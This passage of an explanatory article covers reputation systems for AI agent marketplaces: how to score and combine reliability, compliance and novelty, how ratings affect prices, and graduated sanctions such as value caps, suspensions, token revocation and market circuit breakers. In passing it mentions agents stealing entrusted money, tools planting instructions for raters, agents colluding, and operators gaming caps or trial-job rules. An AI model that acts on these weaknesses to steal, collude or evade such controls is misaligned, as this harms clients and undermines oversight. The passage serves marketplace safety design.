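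The novelty score is available immediately, but only to whoever holds the archive. The furniture maker cannot tell whether the agent sold the same sleeve to a competitor last week, and neither company may want its designs in a shared archive. Evidence of usefulness may take months to arrive, because enough chairs must first reach customers. The distances can also mislead, since an old design described in new words may look original, and a small change to one fold that halves the cardboard used may look like a copy.

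A reliability score can discourage the experiments that an innovativeness score is meant to reward. For example, the standard approach to packaging might work 95% of the time and save the customer €100 when it does, while an experimental approach works 30% of the time and saves €1,000. The average saving is €95 for the standard approach and €300 for the experimental one. But after 20 typical jobs, an agent that used the standard approach would have a beta score of 20/22, or 0.91, and one that experimented would have 7/22, or 0.32. An operator who wanted to protect the agent's score would stop it from experimenting, even though customers would be worse off.

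The customer and the agent could label a job as an experiment before it starts. The reliability score would then depend on whether the agent kept to the budget and reported the results honestly, not on whether the idea worked. The label has to come first because operators would otherwise relabel ordinary failures as experiments.

No reputation system for AI agents appears to score innovativeness. Dey and Viradecha's proposed profile omits it, as do the three recent designs described below. This seems sensible for any score that can restrict an agent, since an agent that translates contracts conventionally has done nothing wrong. Innovativeness would work better as a search filter for customers who want new ideas.

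### Combining the scores

A customer with several hundred candidates needs a way to rank them, but a single score can hide the most important differences between them. Suppose agent A scores 0.95 for reliability, 0.90 for innovativeness and 0.40 for compliance, while agent B scores 0.75 for all three. Both average 0.75, although A breaks the rules in most of the jobs that are checked. The table shows how the two agents compare under other scoring methods.

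| Method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% compliance, 40% reliability, 10% innovativeness | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10% compliance, 40% reliability, 50% innovativeness | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Product of the three scores, each raised to the power 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Equal weights, with a minimum of 0.6 for compliance | Excluded | 0.75 |

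In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in reliability makes up for a loss of 0.1 in compliance. A product penalizes uneven profiles and is zero if any score is zero, but it still lets a strong dimension offset a weak one. With a floor, no other score can compensate for one that is too low. Floors therefore suit requirements that the customer would never compromise on, such as keeping a contract confidential, while weights suit preferences such as speed against price. A floor of 0.6 treats scores of 0.59 and 0.61 very differently, so the scores need enough evidence to make that difference meaningful.

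The right weights depend on the buyer and the job. The furniture maker might give compliance half the weight for its supply contract and far less for a brainstorming session that involves no confidential information. In Griffiths's method, each agent keeps four trust scores for every partner, covering success, cost, timeliness and quality, and the buyer chooses how much each counts for the current job. The scores come from the buyer's own experience, but the same calculation would work with a shared profile.

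The method places each trust score in one of several equal bands, so that a buyer doesn't prefer one supplier to another because of a difference between 0.50000 and 0.50001. With ten bands, a score of 0.42 becomes 5. It also uses the supplier's advertised quality and cost, and reverses the cost so that cheaper suppliers get higher numbers. It then raises each number to the power of its weight, where the weights add up to 1, and multiplies the results. Griffiths gives an example with two suppliers, here called P and Q.

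| | Supplier P | Supplier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised cost | 8 | 10 |
| Advertised quality (out of 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Trust: success | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Trust: cost | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Trust: timeliness | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Trust: quality | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Result with nearly equal weights | 6.74 | 5.41 |
| Result with 90% of the weight on cost and quality | 5.97 | 6.12 |

The same records lead one buyer to choose P and another to choose Q. The second buyer ends up with a supplier whose trust score for success is less than half of its rival's. It would be safer to set a minimum trust score for success first and apply the weights only to the suppliers that meet it.

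Griffiths tested the method in a simulation of shared computing resources, with 30 agents that each had 500 tasks to delegate. Using separate scores led to no fewer failures than using a single trust score, but the quality of completed work was about 30% higher, provided that the method used more than about 20 bands. Completed tasks also cost more than under any other method, although this figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Choosing suppliers by their advertised quality produced the lowest actual quality, because the simulation's unreliable agents tended to exaggerate. The buyer's weights made the most difference when many suppliers were unreliable.

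### Keeping different kinds of work apart

An accurate reliability score can still be a poor guide if the agent earned it on a different kind of job. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate record, or card, for every type of task. Its example is an audit of a financial program that controls $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, but only 10 security tasks, which automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, and 30 expert-reviewed security audits, at 85%. A single score would probably favour the first candidate. The proposed system ignores both debugging cards and prefers the second. The first must put up a larger deposit or lose the job.

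The example depends on recording how thoroughly somebody checked each result. Every entry in *AgentReputation* records the agent, the task, the type of check, the outcome, the strength of the check and the time, with a field for later disputes, reversals or penalties. Checks are ranked by strength, so a program that scans code without running it ranks below automated tests, which rank below an expert who tries to break the code. A customer can therefore ask how many security audits an agent has passed under expert review. If the translation agent's profile worked this way, it would separate contracts checked by a lawyer from those a customer had only skimmed.

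Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure the strength of a check. Ranking the checks does not establish how many automated tests are worth one expert review, and a system would need that number to combine them in a single score. It could instead keep the levels separate and require a minimum number of results at the level the job calls for.

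Narrow cards also divide the evidence into small samples. If an agent has completed 100 jobs, split evenly among 20 types, each card covers only five. Five successes out of five give a beta score of 0.86, but the 95% range for the agent's true success rate runs from 0.54 to almost 1.

*TrustFlow* avoids fixed categories. It represents an agent's reputation as a vector, or list of numbers, in which the direction reflects the agent's fields of expertise and the length reflects how much trust it has accumulated. The full system uses 384 numbers, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose a hospital's agent has a reputation of 3 in medicine and 1 in finance. When it hires another agent for a medical job, it passes on reputation in proportion to its 3 in medicine. When it hires an accountant, it passes on reputation in proportion to its 1 in finance, so its standing in medicine does nothing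 for the accountant. In symbols, if R is the hirer's reputation and e is a vector of length 1 that points towards the topic of the job, the amount passed on before weighting is

max(0, R · e) × e

The dot product R · e measures how closely the hirer's expertise matches the topic. A paid job counts three times as much as an unpaid one. As in EigenTrust, the calculation repeats until the scores settle. The system also represents each search as a vector and ranks agents by the dot product of their reputation with that vector, so one agent can rank well in both medicine and data science.

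*TrustFlow* reports tests with 50 agents in eight fields and ten searches. Usually, 70 to 80% of the top five results came from the right field, and the main version scored 78%. The highest score, 98%, came from a different version that had more than twice as many interactions with readable content and also received credit for an agent's secondary field. Four simulated attacks lowered the main version's score by at most four percentage points, which is only two of the 50 results.

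These figures also counted a result as correct if the agent belonged to the right field, whether or not it did good work. *TrustFlow* mostly treats being hired as an endorsement unless somebody files a complaint, so a popular but careless medical agent could rank highly. The system is better suited to finding candidates than to deciding which of them to hire.

### Rating several qualities at once

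*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a working service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Each rating has an overall score from 0 to 1, with written descriptions of what the levels mean, from harmful to flawless. For example, anything that tries to plant instructions for the rater scores 0. Shared descriptions like these would also help with ERC-8004, where raters use inconsistent scales. The rater also gives the evidence a weight, normally 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection alone.

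A rater can then add scores on seven axes: accuracy, response time, cost, reliability, safety, token efficiency and context efficiency. The last two are specific to language models. Token efficiency reflects how few tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, a job uses. Context efficiency reflects how little of the model's limited working space a tool occupies. A higher score is always better, so 0.9 for response time means a fast response. Other agents can rank candidates on any axis and read the raters' explanations.

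The seven scores are optional, however, and Cairn calculates its headline score only from the overall ratings. If a customer gave the translation agent 0.2 for safety but 0.9 overall, because the translation was excellent, the headline score would include only the 0.9. A customer with a confidential contract would have to look up the safety score separately, and that score might be based on very few ratings.

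Cairn automates rating so that it can happen routinely. An add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends an excerpt from each tool's output to a small language model, which writes the rating. The largest test of automatic rating used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An AI judge rated three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. It gave 73% of the commenters an average above 0.65 and 10% an average below 0.35. These ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03). The site's own popularity score had a median of 116 in the high-rated group and 117 in the low-rated group.

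Separate scores helped explain the low ratings. The low-rated agents averaged 0.73 for good faith and 0.61 for staying on topic, but only 0.23 for reasoning. Most were careless or promoting themselves, and few were malicious. A marketplace that used only their overall scores might have treated them as attackers. A second AI judge rated 3,306 of the comments and mostly agreed with the first, with a correlation of 0.85, though the two differed more on middling comments. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with human experts or with the results of real work. The study used dimensions designed for comments, so it did not test whether the seven axes help agents choose better tools.

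Cairn's search finds bad records less reliably than good ones. Chard and colleagues searched for tools and data sources by describing tasks agents had used them for. The right one appeared among the top five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were negative. Reports of failure tend to resemble the task description less than reports of success do. A customer who searches for "Korean supply contracts" and finds no warnings should therefore not assume there are none.

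How customers use a score also affects how much anyone learns about low-rated agents. In simulations, Chard and colleagues included agents that always gave wrong answers, and measured how well the scores identified them on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy on this scale was 1.00 when customers chose agents at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores, but 0.07 when they refused any agent below a fixed score and level of confidence. The refusals may have protected those customers, but they also stopped new evidence from arriving, so the scores no longer distinguished bad agents from those with too little evidence. A marketplace that sets minimum scores could send low-rated agents occasional low-risk test jobs so that their records continue to reflect how they behave.

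## How does a reputation change the deals an agent gets?

An agent's reputation profile affects its income only through the decisions of potential clients. A better profile could move the translation agent up the search results, persuade the furniture maker to pick it, and let it charge more. The agent could also get larger contracts and easier terms, such as a smaller deposit or earlier payment.

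### Being found and being chosen

A company choosing among several hundred agents will look closely at only a few. Dey and Viradecha propose that Agentverse rank its search results by reputation, price, availability and how well each agent's skills match the request. An agent's position in those results also affects whether it is chosen. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how often AI shopping agents would choose the same product at different places in a list of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured the top of the list, even when it received the products as plain data instead of on a web page. A high rating can therefore help an agent both directly and by moving it up the list.

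AI buyers seem to react to ratings much more strongly than people do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points for 14 of 17 models, compared with 5 points for human participants. Price had more influence when the ratings were equal, which suggests that the models compared ratings first and used price mainly to break ties. Such a buyer might choose a translator rated 0.91 over one rated 0.90 that charges a third less. These experiments used consumer products, so the effect may differ when one agent hires another.

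A formula can make the trade-off between reputation and price deliberate. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a job market in which the platform scores each bid as

score = q^0.6 / x^0.4

Here q is the agent's reputation for that type of task, from 0 to 1, and x is its price as a share of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 can charge 1.5^(0.6/0.4) = 1.84 times as much as one with a reputation of 0.6, or 84% more, and get the same score. If the exponents were swapped, so that price counted for more, it could charge only 31% more. Chiu and colleagues chose these weights for their simulation, so the weights are not evidence of what real customers would pay.

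### Why a client pays more for a good record

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) explains the higher price with a model from labour economics. An agent has a type θ, which covers its abilities, and chooses an action a, which covers the effort and computing power it spends on the job. The job produces a value Z(θ, a), which depends on the type, the action and luck. The client pays the agent p(Z) and keeps Z − p(Z), while the agent bears the cost of the work, c(θ, a). Each side accepts the deal only if it expects to gain.

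Because the client cannot see θ, it may offer every agent a price suited to an average one, and the best agents may turn that price down. Economists call this adverse selection. The agent may also cut corners because the client cannot see a, a problem called moral hazard. For example, an agent that charges by the token can earn more by writing longer answers than the job needs.

Zhang and colleagues model an agent's reputation as f(θ | H), the probability that a client assigns to each possible type θ after seeing the agent's history H. This history can include past results, reviews, test scores and certificates.

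Suppose there are only two types of translation agent. Careful agents deliver a usable contract 90% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. A usable contract is worth €1,000 to the furniture maker, and an unusable one is worth nothing. With no history, the company considers the two types equally likely, so it expects a 70% chance of success and would pay at most €700. If the agent then completes one job successfully, the probability that it is careful becomes

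(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

The expected chance of success on the next job is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 76%, and the highest acceptable price rises to €757.

| History | Probability that the agent is careful | Highest price the client would pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | €700 |
| One success | 64% | €757 |
| One failure | 17% | €567 |
| Ten successes | 99.7% | €899 |
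| Ten successes, then one failure | 98.6% | €894 |

A first failure lowers the price by more than twice as much as a first success raises it, because careless agents fail much more often than careful ones. After ten successes, the client is nearly certain that the agent is careful, so another success barely raises the price and one failure lowers it by only €5. The agent may receive less than these prices, because the model leaves out bargaining, and competing bids could push the price down towards the agent's costs.

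In this model, a new agent might also have reason to work at a loss. Suppose a translation costs any agent €720 to produce, and the furniture maker will need two of them. An agent that accepts €700 for the first job loses €20. If it succeeds, it can earn €37 on the second job, and if it fails, it can decline the second. A careful agent can therefore expect to earn 0.9 × €37 = €33 on the second job, which is more than it lost on the first. A careless agent can expect only about €19, so it would do better not to take the first job. If more jobs would follow, however, the low first price could be worthwhile for careless agents too.

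### What reputation was worth on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) provides a benchmark from a human market. It reports an experiment with John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. Swanson prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities. He gave the same service under every name and listed the two lots in different weeks to keep buyers from noticing the match.

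In the 198 pairs the researchers analysed, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from slightly below zero to about 19%. The established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the premium may have come from Swanson's earlier customers, who bid more often on lots listed under his usual name and could rely on their own experience instead of the public score.

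The researchers then bought postcards from three of the new identities and left each one or two negative ratings. In another 35 matched pairs, the identities with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, and prices did not clearly differ. This sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the headline score, which was the number of positive ratings minus negative ones and barely differed between the sellers.

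Buyers who ignored the negative ratings missed useful information. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and one neutral or negative rating had problems in 2.5% of later sales, compared with 0.7% for new sellers with a clean record. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one bad rating made no detectable difference. The model above predicts the same pattern. An AI buyer could easily read all the ratings, but only if the marketplace supplies them along with the headline score.

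Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger response to bad ratings. Sales grew 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller starting with 100 sales a week would have 122 a week after four weeks of growth, or 72 after four weeks of decline. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but did much less damage.

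These sellers did not receive their negative ratings at random, so the ratings may not have caused the whole decline. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. Some may already have been winding down their business and neglecting customers, which could explain both the bad ratings and the lower sales.

### Larger jobs and easier terms

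Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model how much business an agent gets as a function v(F, M), where F is its score and M is the depth of its record, both from 0 to 1. They assume that an agent gets no business if either is zero, and that a better score brings in more business when the record is deeper.

The simplest formula that fits these assumptions is v = €10,000 × F × M. Raising the score F from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the agent's business from €600 to €900 if M is 0.1, and from €4,800 to €7,200 if M is 0.8. More business also produces more ratings, which add to the agent's record. But an agent entrusted with more money can also steal more, which is Gatta and colleagues' main concern.

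This advantage is larger for software agents because they can run many copies of themselves and accept every job they win. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, a single agent could dominate the market when there was only one type of job. With 64 types and a separate reputation for each, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 to 0.24.

Reputation can also affect when an agent gets paid. Under ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026, the client puts the payment in escrow, the agent delivers the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. *Diagon* (2026), an experimental market for AI agents, guarantees the worker half the price and lets the client decide whether to pay the rest. A client could instead guarantee, for example, 20% to a stranger and 80% to an established agent. On eBay, buyers usually paid before the seller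 shipped and seldom used escrow services, so they relied heavily on reputation.

Deposits cost even honest agents money. If the furniture maker asks for a 20% deposit on a €5,000 contract, the translation agent must lock up €1,000. Over three months at 8% annual interest, this costs €20, a small sum that an established agent would save if the furniture maker waived the deposit.

A good record can also make inspection unnecessary. Suppose a lawyer charges €80 to check a translation and always catches the kind of error that would cost the furniture maker €2,000. If the agent makes such an error in 10% of jobs, the check prevents an average loss of €200 and is worth buying. At an error rate of 3%, the average loss prevented is only €60, so the check costs more than it saves. But if every client stops checking a trusted agent, nobody will notice when its work gets worse. Occasional random checks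 would keep the record informative.

So far the client has set the terms of its own contract. A marketplace can also impose limits on every deal, including caps and suspensions.

### Giving uncertain agents some of the work

The cold start is worst when every client chooses the agent with the highest score. Suppose an established translator succeeds 80% of the time and a newcomer would succeed 95%. The newcomer starts with a beta score of 0.5, so clients keep hiring the established agent and never discover that the newcomer is better. If a client does try the newcomer and it fails its first job through bad luck, its score drops to 0.33 and nobody tries it again.

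An upper confidence bound rule avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's score and choosing the agent with the highest total:

total = average result + √(γ × ln N / n)

Here n is the number of jobs the agent has done, N is the total for all agents, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bonus shrinks as an agent completes more jobs. It grows slowly while other agents get the work, so the rule eventually selects that agent again. γ (gamma) sets how much the rule favours agents whose quality is uncertain, and is commonly set to 2.

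Suppose agent A has succeeded in 80 of 100 jobs and agent B in 2 of 4. The total number of jobs, N, is 104, and its natural logarithm is 4.64.

| Agent | Average result | Bonus with γ = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.52 | 2.02 |

The rule gives the next job to B. If B keeps succeeding half the time, it will get 22 jobs in a row before A gets another. Hiring A for those jobs would produce six or seven more successes on average. With γ = 0.2, B would get only two trial jobs. The smaller value seems better for supply contracts, where a failure is expensive, although it increases the risk of giving up on a good agent that had an unlucky start.

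A single client has little reason to follow such a rule. The furniture maker needs one good translation today, while later clients would get most of the benefit from learning about B. A marketplace could solve this problem by paying for the trial jobs. It would need to limit the number of trials per operator, because the bonus is infinite for an agent that has done no jobs, so an operator could keep collecting trial jobs by registering new agents. Reputation systems can also harm newcomers in ways that a trial job would not fix.

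### DRF, a system that combines ratings and selection

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, combine an upper confidence bound rule with ratings that agents give one another. A core agent receives a task and selects a team. The members propose solutions and rate each other's proposals, but not their own. DRF then calculates agent i's task score as a weighted sum of the ratings it received:

wᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢ × φⱼ, where φⱼ = e^(rⱼ) / Σ e^(rₖ)

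Here wⱼᵢ is the rating that agent j gave agent i, rⱼ is agent j's reputation from the previous round, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole team. Because reputations lie between 0 and 1, a rater with a perfect reputation counts only e (about 2.7) times as much as one with a reputation of zero, so several bad raters could outweigh a good one.

Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. If its task score reaches a threshold set for the task, its reputation r rises to

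r + 0.1 × w × (1 − r)

Otherwise it falls to

r − 0.1 × w × r

On a scale from 0 to 1, an excellent answer scoring 0.9 raises a reputation of 0.5 to 0.545. The formula for poor answers appears to contain a mistake. Lou and colleagues intend worse answers to lower reputation more, but a failing answer scoring 0.5 lowers the same reputation to 0.475, while a terrible one scoring 0.1 lowers it only to 0.495. Replacing w with 1 − w would fix this, and the terrible answer would then lower the reputation to 0.455.

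Agents with a reputation of at least 0.9 join the team automatically. An agent that scored 0.9 every time would need 18 rounds to get there. DRF ranks the others by

δ × reputation + (1 − δ) × cost + uncertainty bonus

The bonus is the one described above with γ = 2, and δ (delta) sets the balance between reputation and cost. As printed, this formula also contradicts its purpose, because it adds the cost, which favours expensive agents, when it should subtract it. With δ = 0.7 and equal reputations and bonuses, an agent with a cost of 0.9 would rank 0.21 above one with a cost of 0.2. DRF chose cheaper agents than its rivals did in the tests, so the software probably used a different formula.

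The tests used groups of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-R1. Some agents were prompted to give mostly wrong answers, some to answer very well, and the rest to give mediocre answers. Across 30 programming problems, the strong agents' reputations rose, the weak agents' fell, and the mediocre agents' fluctuated.

Lou and colleagues then compared DRF with other ways of organising a team. In DyLAN, agents also rate one another, but the system cannot exclude weak agents from later tasks. In Reflexion, agents criticise and revise their work. The table shows the results when each method used three of the 18 available agents for programming and five for logic puzzles. Costs are on a scale from 0 to 1.

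| Method | Programs that passed their tests | Cost | Logic puzzles solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 92.9% | 0.71 | 70.5% | 0.75 |
| DyLAN | 88.3% | 0.81 | 66.2% | 0.83 |
| Reflexion | 86.5% | 0.88 | 60.3% | 0.87 |

DRF also had the best results with 6 and 12 agents, though its lead over DyLAN on logic puzzles was only 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. The tests did not include DRF without the uncertainty bonus, so they do not show how much the bonus contributed. Selection was also easier than it would be in a real market, because the weak agents were designed to be weak and stayed that way. In a real market, two competing translation agents might differ by only a few percentage points.

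## How can a low reputation trigger automatic restrictions?

An agent with a low score can lose work in two ways. Each client can decline to hire it, or an authority that controls access, such as the company running a marketplace, can restrict it for all clients. Suppose 200 companies might hire the translation agent, and their minimum scores range evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent's score falls from 0.85 to 0.70, it loses 75 of its 175 willing clients. If the marketplace also suspends every agent below 0.60, an agent that falls from 0.60 to 0.59 loses all 50 of its remaining clients instead of five.

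Clients can refuse a low-scoring agent individually without any central authority, and a mistaken refusal loses the agent only one client. But these refusals protect only the clients who check the score, so a careless agent can keep working for those who don't. A marketplace-wide restriction protects all clients at once, but a mistaken one affects the agent's work with all of them. The difference shrinks if most clients use the same scoring service with the same default threshold, because their separate refusals then have the same effect as a suspension, even though nobody decided to suspend the agent.

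Software agents give marketplaces an extra reason to enforce limits centrally. *Deliberative Curation* points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent punished today may have no record of it tomorrow. Its protocol therefore enforces sanctions through access controls rather than relying on the agent to change its behaviour. An attentive operator may still respond to the threat of losing access, but the controls limit the damage even if nobody does.

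### From a warning to exclusion

The sanctions in *Deliberative Curation* start with warnings and progress to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans. The table shows how a marketplace for paid work might use a similar series, with thresholds that are only examples.

| Restriction | Possible trigger | Who carries it out | How the agent gets it lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Score below 0.80, or a minor breach | The marketplace notifies the agent and its operator | It expires after a month without another breach |
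| Closer checks | Score below 0.75 | The marketplace sends some of the agent's work to a reviewer | A set number of jobs pass review |
| Value cap | Score below 0.70 | The escrow service rejects larger contracts | The cap rises as the estimated risk falls |
| Loss of permissions | Score below 0.65, or signs of misuse | The owner of the data or tool cancels the agent's access | The operator fixes the cause and applies again |
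| Suspension | Score below 0.60, or a serious breach under investigation | The marketplace hides the agent and blocks new jobs | The agent passes supervised test jobs, or the investigation clears it |
| Exclusion | Proven grave misconduct, or repeated suspensions | A person at the marketplace approves it, and software revokes the agent's identity | Only a successful appeal reverses it |

These thresholds can be slow to take effect. Suppose the translation agent has long succeeded 90% of the time, the marketplace uses a forgetting factor of 0.98, and a faulty update makes every job fail. The agent would receive a warning after 6 failures and a value cap after 12, but it would fail 20 contracts before its suspension. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the marketplace would suspend the agent after 4 failures, but ordinary bad luck would trigger warnings very often.

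Automatic restrictions also need better evidence than most public ratings provide. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the feedback records on each of the three blockchains they studied had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. If a marketplace suspended agents based on such records, anyone with a few spare accounts could get a competitor suspended.

### Setting a value cap

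A value cap limits how much a client can lose while the agent's reliability is in doubt. Suppose a marketplace tolerates an expected loss of $10 per job, and there is a 2% chance that the agent will lose or steal the job's entire value. The largest job it should allow is

cap = tolerated expected loss / chance of total loss = $10 / 0.02 = $500

The cap would be $200 at a 5% chance of total loss and $2,000 at a 0.5% chance. The formula uses the chance of a total loss, such as a stolen payment, rather than the agent's ordinary failure rate. That rate also includes smaller losses, such as a clumsy translation that might cost a fifth of its price to repair.

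Estimating the chance of a total loss is harder than using the formula. A marketplace could use the beta formula, counting total losses as failures and all other outcomes as successes. After n jobs without a total loss, the estimated chance is 1/(n + 2), and the cap is $10 × (n + 2). A more cautious marketplace could use the highest chance reasonably consistent with the record, such as the upper end of a range that contains the true value with 95% probability.

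| Jobs without a total loss | Estimated chance of one | Cap | Cautious estimate | Cautious cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $20 | 95% | $11 |
| 50 | 1.9% | $520 | 5.7% | $175 |
| 500 | 0.2% | $5,020 | 0.6% | $1,677 |

This rule eases the cold start by letting newcomers take small jobs. But each clean job adds $10 to the ordinary cap, however little the job was worth. An operator could translate 500 menus at $1 each and then qualify for a $5,000 contract. The marketplace could prevent this by counting only jobs similar in size to the one on offer.

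A limit on each job is also not enough if an agent can do many jobs at once. Gatta and colleagues' concern about theft applies to everything entrusted to an agent at one time, and an agent with ten $500 jobs in progress could disappear with $5,000. The cap should therefore apply to the total value of unfinished work across all of one operator's agents. This would also stop a client and an agent from avoiding the limit by splitting a large contract into several small ones.

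### Getting access back

If a marketplace suspends agents below 0.60 and restores them at 0.60, an agent near the threshold can move in and out of suspension. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one failure lowers a score of 0.61 to 0.56, and two successes bring it back to 0.63. Clients would see the agent disappear and return every few jobs, even though its quality had not changed.

A higher threshold for restoring access prevents this. If the agent had to reach 0.70, it would need five successes in a row instead of two. An agent that still fails 40% of its jobs has a 36% chance of passing two in a row but only an 8% chance of passing five. If its operator has fixed the fault and it now succeeds 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of passing all five. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat works the same way, switching the heating on at one temperature and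 off at a slightly higher one.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related problem in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, where a task could bounce between two barely qualified agents. They suggest waiting periods before an agent can bid again, reputation scores that change more gradually, and fees that rise with each reassignment. Waiting periods would work for suspensions too, but making scores change more gradually would also delay the response to a real fault.

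A suspended agent also needs a way to produce new evidence. In *Deliberative Curation*, the evidence behind an idle agent's score fades but the score stays the same, so waiting would never lift the agent back over a threshold. The low-risk test jobs suggested earlier for low-rated agents would let it produce that evidence. The marketplace could also end the suspension after a fixed time and return the agent to the capped stage, with its old score still visible.

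### When one act is enough

An average smooths out single events, which is a serious weakness when the event is a leaked contract. If the marketplace recorded a leak as an ordinary failure, it would barely lower the translation agent's score after 1,900 good ratings. *Deliberative Curation* weights violations differently, giving low weights to poor content and high weights to abusing the system or coordinating with other agents. But a weight large enough to move a score based on 1,900 ratings would also drastically lower the score of any agent with a short record.

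It is simpler to restrict an agent directly for some acts, whatever its score. This is reasonable when the harm is hard to undo and there is direct evidence of the act, such as a log showing that the agent sent a furniture maker's contract outside the company's system. A sudden run of bad ratings is not enough, because ratings are easy to fake. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the response to a failure depends mainly on whether the damage is reversible. If a reversible task fails, another agent can take over automatically, but a failure in an irreversible, critical task must lead to immediate termination or a human decision.

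The marketplace can freeze an agent before deciding on a punishment. *Deliberative Curation* describes a similar procedure for illegal content and leaked personal data. Any agent can file an urgent report, and a designated reviewer quickly assesses it. If the report is credible, the system hides the content until a full review decides whether to restore it. An agent that files an unfounded report loses more reputation than one that loses an ordinary dispute. A marketplace could freeze agents in the same way, but a wrongly frozen agent would lose income that it would not recover when the freeze was lifted.

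*Deliberative Curation* quarantines agents that are broken rather than dishonest. Their votes count for less and their contributions wait in a slower queue, but their faults do not count towards a ban. If the operator does not repair the agent in time, the ordinary sanctions begin. The protocol treats random errors as signs of a malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent. This test could easily misclassify a broken agent as dishonest, because software faults, such as failing on every scanned document, are often systematic too. The protocol's simulation never triggered any sanctions, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

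### Cancelling permissions when a score drops

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes "graduated authority", in which agents with little trust work under value caps and mandatory oversight that loosen as their reputation improves. The furniture maker's system might issue a digital token that gives the translation agent access to one contract until the job ends. If the translation agent hires another agent to lay out the pages, it can pass on only the access needed for the layout. If the translation agent's score drops suddenly, or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels both agents' tokens.

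This protects the contract but leaves the furniture maker without a translation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the original agreement could name a backup agent, which would automatically take over the job and the payment if the first agent missed a checkpoint. If a client has to auction the job again, the agent that defaulted may have to pay any increase in price. Any marketplace that suspends agents automatically will need a rule like these for unfinished work.

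The framework does not define a sudden drop, and the right definition depends on how the score is calculated. If the system cancelled tokens after a fall of 0.05, an agent that usually succeeds 90% of the time would lose them after one failure with a forgetting factor of 0.9, but only after three failures in a row with a factor of 0.98. A falling score reflects what the agent has done, while the other trigger, an alert from monitoring software, may reflect only a suspicion about what it is doing. Tomašev and colleagues propose both triggers but do not test them.

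Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to a whole market in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They are concerned that many agents with modest abilities could become dangerous when working together, even if each one is safe alone. Among many other safeguards, they want an agent's reputation to determine whether it can take part in certain activities. Within moments of a breach of trust, the market would revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its deposit and mark its past transactions for investigation. The agent would lose the deposit only after an independent AI overseer had verified malicious or negligent conduct. Freezing the deposit first would prevent the operator from withdrawing it during the investigation.

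*Distributional AGI Safety* also includes restrictions that don't depend on a bad record. Circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices crash, would respond to warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents. The mildest versions would raise fees or limit the rate of requests for particular agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Normal trading would resume once somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The market could also quarantine an agent whose benchmark results suddenly improved, since a jump in ability might be dangerous.

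Predicted danger triggers these measures, so even an agent with a perfect reputation could face them. It would make sense to leave them out of the agent's reputation record, because a pause that affects the whole market is not evidence of how any one agent behaved. This framework is also an untested proposal.

### Acting on a forecast of misconduct

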